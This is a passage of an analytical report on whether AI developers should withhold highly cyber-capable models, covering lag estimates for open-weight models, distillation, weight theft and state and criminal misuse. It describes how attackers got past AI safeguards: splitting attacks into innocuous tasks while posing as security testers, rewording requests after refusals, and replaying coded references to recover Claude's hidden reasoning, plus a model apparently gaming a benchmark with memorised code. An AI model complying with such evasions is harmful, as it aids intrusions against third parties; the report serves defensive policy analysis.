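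A longer hold may even slow defenders down. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) studied how long a coordinator should keep a flaw secret while the software's maker writes a patch. In their model, makers typically release patches later than would be best for society, so the coordinator does better to shorten the protected period to pressure them. More time also does not always produce a better patch. Their model concerns individual flaws, but the same incentive could apply to an AI hold. If software makers expected the hold to last six months and put the work off, the outcome would be the one in the second row of the table, not the one in the fourth that the AI developer had hoped for.

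### When the dates are uncertain

The worked example treats every date as known, which makes vetted access look more reliable than it would be. Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish before an attacker finds a substitute and before the public release. He assumes that each side has a constant chance of finishing in any given month. If *d* is the defenders' monthly rate, *a* the attackers' and *W* the length of the hold in months, the chance is:

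d ÷ (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a)W))

The rate is one divided by the average time. With the averages from the worked example, the rates are 1/4 for defenders, 1/2 for states and 1/6 for criminals. Over a six-month hold with vetted access, defenders would have about a 33% chance of finishing in time against states and about 55% against criminals. Where the table shows zero for criminals, defenders now have only slightly better than an even chance. Lengthening the hold would not help much, because even an endless one would raise defenders' chance against criminals only to 60%. Faster fixing would help more. With a six-month hold, cutting the average fixing time from four months to two would raise that chance to about 74%.

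*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model, in which an attacker and a defender race over up to three flaws in weekly rounds. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. Each step has a weekly chance of success, which rises with the quality of the AI model.

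For a single flaw, their estimates imply that an attacker with Mythos Preview needs about seven weeks on average to build a working exploit, while a defender with the same model needs about ten to ship a patch. If both have only the older Opus 4.6, the attacker needs about twelve weeks and the defender about thirteen. Giving everyone the stronger model therefore speeds up both sides but widens the attacker's lead, because the attacker has fewer steps to complete and Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits. If only the defender had Mythos Preview, the patch would ship on average about two weeks before the attacker had a working exploit.

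Landolt and colleagues found that giving the model to defenders first was better in 80% to 95% of simulation runs, depending on which pair of models they compared. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start in their main case was 24 weeks. Attacks were about a fifth less frequent with that head start than with immediate release, and it also worked better than withholding the model from both sides.

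That result supports vetted access over both immediate release and a total hold, but the 24-week figure deserves little weight. Landolt and colleagues chose the penalty for delay themselves, and the success rates came from a panel of experts simulated by a language model. More importantly, their attacker has no route of its own to the new AI model and must wait for the developer's release. Critics dispute that assumption for states, so the analysis cannot settle the argument about them. It is a better guide to attackers who would have to wait.

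### What the example leaves out

The example measures delay in months rather than damage, and gives every kind of attacker the same weight. Delaying ten thousand amateurs may prevent more harm than delaying a single intelligence service, or much less if the service would have shut down a power grid. Commey's simulations suggest that these differences in harm matter a great deal. He compared four policies, from controlled access to downloadable weights with few restrictions, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access came out best in 2.5% of cases in the quarter of the range where opportunists did the least harm, and in 38.2% in the quarter where they did the most. How quickly sophisticated attackers found substitutes had a smaller effect. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. But they suggest that estimates of how many opportunists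 a release would enable, and how much harm they would do, deserve as much attention as estimates of what China can build.

Intent also matters, because an attacker with the capability may not use it at once, or at all. Lohn notes that states may fear retaliation, and often break into networks to collect information or to keep the option of a later attack. Criminals usually act quickly because they get paid for causing an effect. A month of exposure may therefore produce more visible damage from criminals, but states that break in during that month can stay in the network and do harm years later.

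Safeguarded release is hard to place in the table because a filter can stop some people and not others. A perfect filter would give every defender the benefit of vetted access, with two months of exposure to states and none to criminals. A filter that stopped no one would have the same effect as immediate release. If a filter stopped attackers but also refused enough legitimate requests to lengthen fixing time from four months to six, defenders would have four months of exposure to states and none to criminals. They would then be no better off against states than under immediate release.

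Finally, the example leaves out organisations that never use the model but rely on their suppliers' fixes. Through those fixes, a small group of vetted defenders can protect far more people than it contains. But attackers can learn from the same fixes. In simulations by Landolt and colleagues, attackers with two flaws to work on built up to 54% of their exploits from published patches when users were slow to install them. When users installed patches fast enough, attackers built no exploits from them.

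## Can state attackers build or steal the same capability anyway?

The worked example assumed that states would have an equivalent model two months after an American developer finished its own. If the real gap is close to zero, a total hold delays defenders without slowing states. If it is six months or more, the critics' argument is much weaker. Most of the public evidence is about China, which has the strongest AI industry outside the United States.

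### Building an equivalent

The Chinese state can use anything its companies publish, so it could have had a given capability by the time a Chinese model with that capability was made public, if not earlier.

In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, then Moonshot's newest model. It scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The assessment included ExploitBench, which gives a model a vulnerability and tests whether it can develop a complete exploit (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

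Chinese models improved quickly after that. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had found for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, which would be before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it performed about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, from June, although neither model completed the hardest network in the test.

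This evidence suggests that Moonshot, a Chinese company, reached the Mythos level about six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and possibly sooner. Moonshot had deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, so it probably had a stronger hacking model than the one it released.

China is short of computing power. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that American capacity would be more than ten times China's if the United States exported no advanced chips. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said in early 2026 that the gap with American models might be widening. The shortage limits how many large models Chinese companies can train and how many customers they can serve, but it matters less to a hacking unit that already has a model. A state could easily afford many searches like the one Anthropic ran on OpenBSD, even on inefficient hardware.

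Any estimate of how much further ahead the state's undisclosed systems might be relies mostly on inference. Remler documents that Chinese law requires every organisation to assist national intelligence work and gives the authorities access to the parameters of generative models. Military procurement records show growing use of models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, some of it for intelligence tasks. It is reasonable to infer that a state agency could get a company's model before the public does, without its safeguards, and train it further on secret exploits. For recent models, that might mean a head start of some weeks. Moonshot, for example, offered K3.1 Pro as a service in October and published the weights in November.

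A secret model far ahead of the companies' own is less likely, because it would need the same scarce chips and researchers. In June, according to Axios, the Chinese security company 360 Technology said it had developed its own version of Mythos. If true, that took China about two months, as in the worked example. But the July test casts doubt on the claim, because one of China's leading models scored less than half as well as the American ones. Remler accepts that unclassified sources cannot fully establish how ready Chinese systems are for military use. The open letter's claim that China has private capabilities is therefore plausible if it means a lead of weeks over the public models, but there is little public evidence for a lead of many months.

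### Stealing the weights

A spy who copied a model's weights could run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The theft could happen before the developer announced the model, so holding back its release would not delay that attacker.

In 2024, the research organisation RAND examined this risk and concluded that if AI improved rapidly, protecting the weights well enough would take far more investment than the industry was on course to make. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and estimated which of them each class of attacker could carry out, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced state operations. They then defined five levels of security to match these classes.

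A later RAND study looked at algorithmic insights, the know-how behind training a model. Developers can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but know-how is spread across documents, messages and employees' heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A state that stole it would still need the chips to train a model, but could avoid many failed experiments.

No theft of a leading American developer's withheld weights is publicly known. The nearest cases fall well short of one:

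- In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) recalls.
- A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt failed, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).
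- Outsiders have used Mythos Preview without authorisation, but that did not give them its weights.

This record is weak evidence that no theft has happened. As SecurityWeek points out, a skilled intruder can copy weights without changing the original file, so the owner may never notice. The behaviour of Chinese AI companies is slightly better evidence. They spent much of 2026 collecting answers from American models through fraudulent accounts, which would make less sense if they already had the weights. But an intelligence service might keep stolen weights to itself, so this is stronger evidence about the companies than about the state.

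### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records its answers and, if possible, its reasoning, and trains its own model to reproduce them. This requires access to the stronger model, so holding that model back blocks distillation much more directly than it blocks building the capability independently or stealing the model.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that when the company released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

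By September Anthropic had identified further campaigns from seven Chinese companies. It attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Moonshot and DeepSeek also got round a protection that hides Claude's full reasoning. Claude normally returns a coded reference in place of that reasoning, but the two companies saved these references, entered them in new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text.

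On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made similar accusations against six named Chinese companies and said that China's government was probably aware of their campaigns, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. CyberScoop reported that the agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

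China's Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless, said developers everywhere use distillation, and threatened countermeasures against any American action. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, added that the American agencies had provided no evidence.

In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying American technology for Kimi K3, and officials named Fable 5 as one of the sources. According to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable 5 had gone public only 15 days before K3's launch. Xian left out the three days in June when Fable 5 was first on sale, but even those came only five weeks before the launch. Fable 5 is therefore unlikely to have been K3's main source, though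 Moonshot could have used it late in training and had been able to copy older Claude models for much longer.

Anthropic competes with the accused companies and supports export controls on chips, so it gains from these accusations. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns against their models, and researchers at Graphistry, a firm that tested GLM-5.2, suspected that Z.ai had distilled it from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Large-scale copying very likely took place, but it is much less clear how many months it saved, and no one appears to have published a measurement.

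Holding a model back seems to protect it from being copied. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, the models it kept from the public. Safeguards also helped. Z.ai first tried to copy Fable 5's hacking skills, but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

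Z.ai still released a model that was good at building exploits. Anthropic's research suggests one reason: training a model on a stronger model's general reasoning can improve its hacking skills, even if the copied exchanges contain little about hacking. When one developer holds back its best model, copiers lose only the difference in capability between that model and the best one they can still use. They would lose more if every leading developer did the same.

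### Doing without the model

Top intelligence services employ people who find flaws and write exploits, and they keep some zero-days for later use. Withholding an AI model also does not remove hackers who are already inside a network. In August 2025, before Anthropic had announced any Mythos-class model, CISA and its partners warned that Chinese state hackers were running a sustained campaign to gain long-term access to critical infrastructure networks around the world.

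Defenders with the model could threaten a state's stock of zero-days, though, if they find and fix the same flaws. Two studies from 2017, when humans did most of the searching, estimated how often different people find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before public disclosure, and outsiders found about 5.7% of a given stockpile in a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used public records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and estimated that 15% to 20% of them had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

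The studies may differ because public records include many flaws that a lot of people are looking for, while a private collection contains flaws that someone chose to keep. At those rates, a state with 100 zero-days would lose about 3 to 11 of them in six months.

AI could cause states to lose many more of the vulnerabilities they have stockpiled. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Some of these were probably in a state's stockpile, but outsiders can't tell how many. If the overlap is large, a leading state loses more when defenders get the model than when its own hackers have to wait for it. Withholding the model from everyone would then protect the state's stockpile, which would shrink if vetted defenders had access.

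A state can also use AI to replace what it loses. Anthropic found a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, probably in Changsha, who had automated the search for flaws in network equipment. Their system took apart the equipment's software, proposed possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on lab copies until one worked. Using commercially available Claude models, it produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. The group's link to the Chinese state is uncertain. It carried out reconnaissance on foreign governments and collected material of interest to Chinese intelligence, but two of its members were undergraduates and all the victims of its hands-on break-ins were in China.

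### State hackers have used released models

Some states have repeatedly risked detection by using an American company's service. They would have little reason to do so if they had equally good tools of their own.

The best-known case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude.

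In one example, Claude took one to four hours to scan a target, find a flaw and write an exploit, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. But the hackers broke into only a handful of the targets and relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. Claude's output also included login details that did not work and public information described as important discoveries, so the operators had to check it.

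Some security specialists were sceptical. Dan Tentler, the founder of Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do things that other users could not. Anthropic's account also included no technical traces, such as server addresses, that outsiders could use to check it. More importantly for the argument about holding back models, the 80% to 90% figure measures how the group divided its work, not how much less it would have achieved without Claude.

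Anthropic published more detail on its later cases, including a Russian espionage operation that used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware. If the malware was detected, the agents rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft had already described the group's method of attacking hotel guests through the Wi-Fi, which supports part of Anthropic's account.

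State hackers use open-weight models as well. Google reported in November 2025 that APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, had used malware that used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to generate commands to run on victims' machines. Some customers of Chinese AI services were also using an American model without knowing it. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed their requests to Claude, including those of a user probably connected to China's military.

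These cases are strong evidence that states gain something from a release. Even skilled Russian spies found Claude useful enough to build their operation around it. But the cases cannot show how much state hacking depends on American models. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated groups may choose open-source ones to avoid being watched. All of Anthropic's cases also involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, so any estimate of how much states would gain from the release of a stronger model is still an inference.

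State attackers also risk being caught by the provider when they use a Western service. Anthropic banned the Chinese group's accounts, warned affected organisations and passed intelligence to the authorities. Attackers avoid that risk if they run a Chinese model on their own machines, and they have less reason to use a Western service as Chinese models improve.

### How many months a hold costs a state

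A reasonable estimate is that a hold delays China's leading services by three to five months, though never by longer than the hold itself lasts. Chinese companies seem to have needed four to six months to match a Mythos-class model, and the state could probably use their models some weeks before release. The delay would be zero if China had stolen the weights, and might be longer if every leading Western developer withheld its best model, which would make copying harder.

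The result of the worked example depends on when the state gets its own equivalent. The table shows how many months defenders are exposed to the state for several possible dates. It still assumes that defenders need four months to fix their software, or one month if they have used a total hold to prepare.

| State has an equivalent at | Immediate release | Six-month total hold | Six-month total hold, defenders prepare | Six-month hold, vetted access from month 0 |
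|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 (stolen weights) | 4 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Month 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Month 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Month 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

If defenders prepare, the total hold does as well as immediate release if the state gets its equivalent at month 3. That is the low end of the estimated range for China, so on these figures such a hold would probably help a little even against China, unless China had stolen the model. If defenders do not prepare, the total hold is worse than immediate release if China needs less than six months. Vetted access is at least as good as immediate release in every row.

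These figures cover only access to a model. In practice, a leading service would lose less because it can keep using its existing exploits and access to networks. The figures also apply only to 2026. If Chinese developers catch up faster with the next generation of models, the same six-month hold will delay China less.

Iran and North Korea have no AI companies close to the leaders, so they would mostly have to wait for someone else to release an open-weight model. AISI estimates that such models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks. A six-month hold could therefore delay these states by four to six months, or somewhat less if they could use a Chinese model online before its developer published the weights.

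Russia has some of the world's most capable state hackers but no AI developer to rival China's. Holding back an American model could therefore delay Russia's hackers nearly as long as Iran's or North Korea's, even though Russia's would be far better at using the model once they had it.

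## How soon do criminals and others get a comparable model?

Like North Korea, most criminals depend on what others publish. Some will try to trick a closed model's filters, and the rest have to wait for an open-weight model that is just as good. The open-weight lag is the time from a closed model's release, or from its announcement if the developer withholds it, to the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. This lag is the longest a hold can delay these attackers, because once the open-weight model is out, withholding the closed one no longer denies them anything.

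### The British measurement

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is the most complete public measurement. AISI ran the same two kinds of test on two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, as it had run on closed models.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks that each need a particular skill, such as breaking encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight call for an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5,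 which was five months older.

The second test, "The Last Ones", is an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not a leading hacking model even then. AISI's overall figure of four to seven months therefore applies to the better of the two open-weight models.

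In the institute's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months, so the lag had shrunk.

Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model against about 70 networks for the price of one run with Opus, which might suit a criminal with no particular victim in mind.

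AISI listed several limits to its tests. It did not tune the open-weight models for best performance, so they may be slightly better than the results suggest. The simulated network has no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI also gives the network results less weight than the short-task results, since it has few such networks and a model may stall because of poor planning rather than poor hacking. The most important limit for the argument about holds is that the open-weight models matched only closed models from November 2025 to February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made a much larger jump in April, and AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat it.

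### Why other estimates differ

In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated the model's hacking ability as equal to that of Opus 4.6. AISI's short tasks gave almost the same result. CAISI combined several tests using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests.

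Lyptus Research measured how long a human would need for the tasks a model can complete. Across 291 tasks, it found that open-source models trail the best models by about 5.7 months, The Decoder reports. The length of task the best models can complete has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open-source model with that lag can complete tasks about half as long.

Two later estimates concern GLM-5.3. One is the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many hacking tests. The other is Irregular's, based on GLM-5.3's attempts at 13 attack scenarios. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

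| Tester | Type of test | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 |
| CAISI | Several tests combined | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Lyptus Research | Length of task | Several | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, in Barry | Many tests combined | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Irregular, in Pogorelec | Multi-stage attacks | GLM-5.3 | up to 8 |

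The lag tends to be longer on tests that require a model to carry out a long attack by itself. The measured lag also depends on whether a test is hard enough to separate the best models. GPT-5.5 looked equal to Mythos Preview on a range of older hacking tests, but Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was ahead on newer exploit-writing tests.

ExploitBench, one of those newer tests, consists of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Its highest grade is for an exploit that lets the attacker run any code. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview achieved this for 21 of the flaws in May, and that no other model tested under the same conditions achieved it for any. According to NIST, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not achieve it for any of them in July. On that measure, the lag behind Mythos Preview was already more than three months and still growing. By contrast, GLM-5.2's four-month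 lag behind an older model suggested that open-weight developers were close behind.

Kimi K3 did better on the simulated network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the attack in one of ten runs. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten by May. One success in ten may be enough for a criminal with many possible victims, although on a real network the nine failures might lead to his detection.

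The lag also depends on how much a criminal can spend. When Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3-Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million, the tasks it could handle went from about 3 hours of human work to more than 10. A well-funded criminal with an older model may therefore do better than a poorly funded one with a newer model.

The lag between two models can be measured only after the second one catches up. In an example from *How far behind are open models?*, OpenAI's o1-preview passed a certain score in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed it 4.3 months later. A developer deciding in September whether to hold back o1-preview would have had to guess that lag. According to the same article, such comparisons can also be biased because the first model to pass a given score has often had a lucky run. If testers try more closed models than open ones, that luck makes the lag look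 longer than it is.

Memorized code can make the lag look shorter than it is. Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code memorized in training. A model that has memorized the original program can spot what the testers changed, but a real zero-day has no clean original to compare against. Closed models also use memorized code, so this may affect the scores more than the ranking.

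### GLM-5.3, 129 days later

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. For about two weeks, it gave the model only to selected security partners. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed no Chinese developer had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying a model's weights. A little under five months after Anthropic's announcement, Z.ai published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

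There is good evidence that GLM-5.3 is comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits, but weaker evidence for other skills. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for the newer Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen. CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 21.4% for GLM-5.2. The comparison is rough because Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently, but it puts GLM-5.3 just behind Mythos Preview. Z.ai's figure is consistent with a later finding by Japan's AI Safety Institute that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

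Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in September that models with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", citing GLM-5.3. They also reported that CAISI had found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and has a commercial reason to present rival models without safeguards as dangerous. But it had little to gain from telling customers that a free model had nearly caught up in five months.

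Epoch AI's estimate is less favorable, putting GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. That makes it about as capable as the best closed models were in January or February, which is roughly where AISI and CAISI had placed the much weaker GLM-5.2. The most likely explanation is that Epoch AI's index includes skills at which GLM-5.3 improved less. For an attacker who mainly wants working exploits, the exploit tests should matter more.

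Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 in the British network tests, so it can serve as the comparison for readers who doubt that GLM-5.3 was a match. Its weights came out about five months after Mythos 5 and about seven months after Mythos Preview. Open-weight models therefore probably took between five and seven months to match Mythos Preview, depending on whether one counts GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro as its equal.

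Z.ai's own postponement accounts for only two weeks of that time, and it did not produce safeguards that would stop a criminal. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack tasks. In CAISI's tests, its predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit without stating a bad purpose. Anyone can retrain downloaded weights to stop refusing, so a longer postponement might not have helped much either, unless Z.ai had used it to warn software makers about the flaws the model could find. Z.ai did some of this. According to Axios, it said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and offered to scan open-source projects.

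Anyone who has the weights also needs hardware that can run them. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts GLM-5.2 at about 750 billion parameters, and CAISI needed data-centre chips to run it. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model. An organised gang can rent data-centre chips, perhaps under a false name, but an amateur can't run the model on a gaming computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best closed ones within a year or less. If that still holds, amateurs will have to wait until about spring 2027 to run something like Mythos Preview on their own machines.

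### Is a delay of five to seven months worth having?

In late June 2026, before GLM-5.3 existed, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they thought AI models specialised for cyber attacks were only months away. They wanted every organisation, and society as a whole, to prepare (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*).

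The security writer Tom Uren took the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep these abilities away from criminals. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), he argues that ordinary hacking doesn't need the best model. His main example is a young man in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He had little skill and gave vague instructions, but the models found the flaws and wrote the exploits. He told them that his victims had authorised the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got his way by rewording the request.

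Uren thinks the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local machine. He sees little use in stricter filters or export bans, because a filter can't distinguish a criminal from a hired tester without information about the user's intent. He thinks governments should instead prepare for everyone to have a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk, and calls trying to prevent this an "unwinnable battle".

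Uren is persuasive about ordinary hacking. If a beginner can break into 14 companies with last year's models, withholding this year's won't protect companies like those. Saxe likewise considers GLM-5.2 a more urgent problem than Mythos. But Uren concedes that open-weight models could not yet run whole campaigns on their own. When he wrote, the best of them scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Withholding a model could still delay criminals who wanted exploits for new flaws in browsers and operating systems, and it did for another two months.

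Some commentary that summer blurred the difference between finding bugs and exploiting them. SecureWorld's *Alert* argued that GLM-5.2 undermined the case for restricting Mythos, and its headline said GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs. But Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview mainly because it could turn bugs into exploits, and GLM-5.2 was still poor at that.

AISI expects the same outcome as Uren but calls the lag "preparation time", when defenders with the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. On this view, a temporary delay is still useful. Five months is enough to fix many flaws in a browser, though perhaps not to replace old equipment in a water plant. The Five Eyes warning fits AISI's reading at least as well as Uren's, since telling people to act now makes sense only if they still have time.

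Closed models also keep improving during the lag. When criminals got GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, some vetted defenders already had Mythos 5, which scored 78.0%. If those defenders keep getting each new model about five months early, they can look for flaws that the attackers' models will not find until later. A total hold would remove this advantage by denying those defenders access.

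### Does a hold make the lag longer?

Holding back a model could also lengthen the lag before rivals catch up, because they could not copy its answers without access to it. GLM-5.3 suggests that this effect is limited. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2 and credited all the improvement to further training, including more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Z.ai announced the two models only 59 days apart.

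Exploit-writing suits this kind of training because a computer can check whether an exploit works. The developer needs flawed programs for the model to practise on, but not a stronger model to provide the answers. Z.ai has a reason to stress its own training, since Anthropic accuses it of copying. But both accounts can be true. Copied answers from Opus 4.6 may have given the model a better start, and practice could then have improved it further; withholding Mythos Preview did not prevent either method.

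The measurements do not show a clear increase in the lag since the holds began. AISI's estimate of four to seven months compares GLM-5.2 with closed models released between November 2025 and February 2026, before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. The lag was about five to seven months for Mythos Preview and about five for Mythos 5, both of which Anthropic restricted. Epoch AI estimates that the lag in general ability, which covers much more than hacking, has averaged four months since January 2026, up from three in its October 2025 estimate. But the four-month average includes months before the first hold.

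These numbers are too rough to rule out an effect of a month or so. Mythos Preview was also a bigger jump than earlier models, so one might have expected rivals to take longer to match it, with or without a hold. If Anthropic had sold it openly in April, Chinese developers could have copied its answers and perhaps caught up by July, but no one can test that now.

In the worked example, a five-month lag means criminals get a comparable model by their own route at month 5 instead of month 6. A six-month total hold then exposes unprepared defenders to criminals for five months, one month longer than immediate release would. Defenders who use the hold to prepare are exposed for two months. With vetted access from the start, defenders finish at month 4, a month before criminals get their model.

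If the hold also lengthened the lag to six months, unprepared defenders under a total hold would again be exposed for four months, the same as under immediate release. A lag longer than the hold would not help them further. Defenders with vetted access would gain another month. They might need it, because the example allows only four months for installing fixes and many organisations take longer.

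## What do attackers do with cheap, capable models?

Holding back a model can keep it from most criminals for about five to seven months. How useful that delay is depends on what they would do with the model. Supporters of delay expect such models to let beginners carry out attacks that used to need an expert, and to let lone operators attack hundreds of victims at once. The evidence from 2026 is stronger for lone operators attacking many victims than for beginners carrying out expert attacks.

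### Turning fixes into exploits

Many attackers use published fixes to build exploits for systems that haven't been patched yet, instead of looking for new flaws. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that work Anthropic's models could do in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*.

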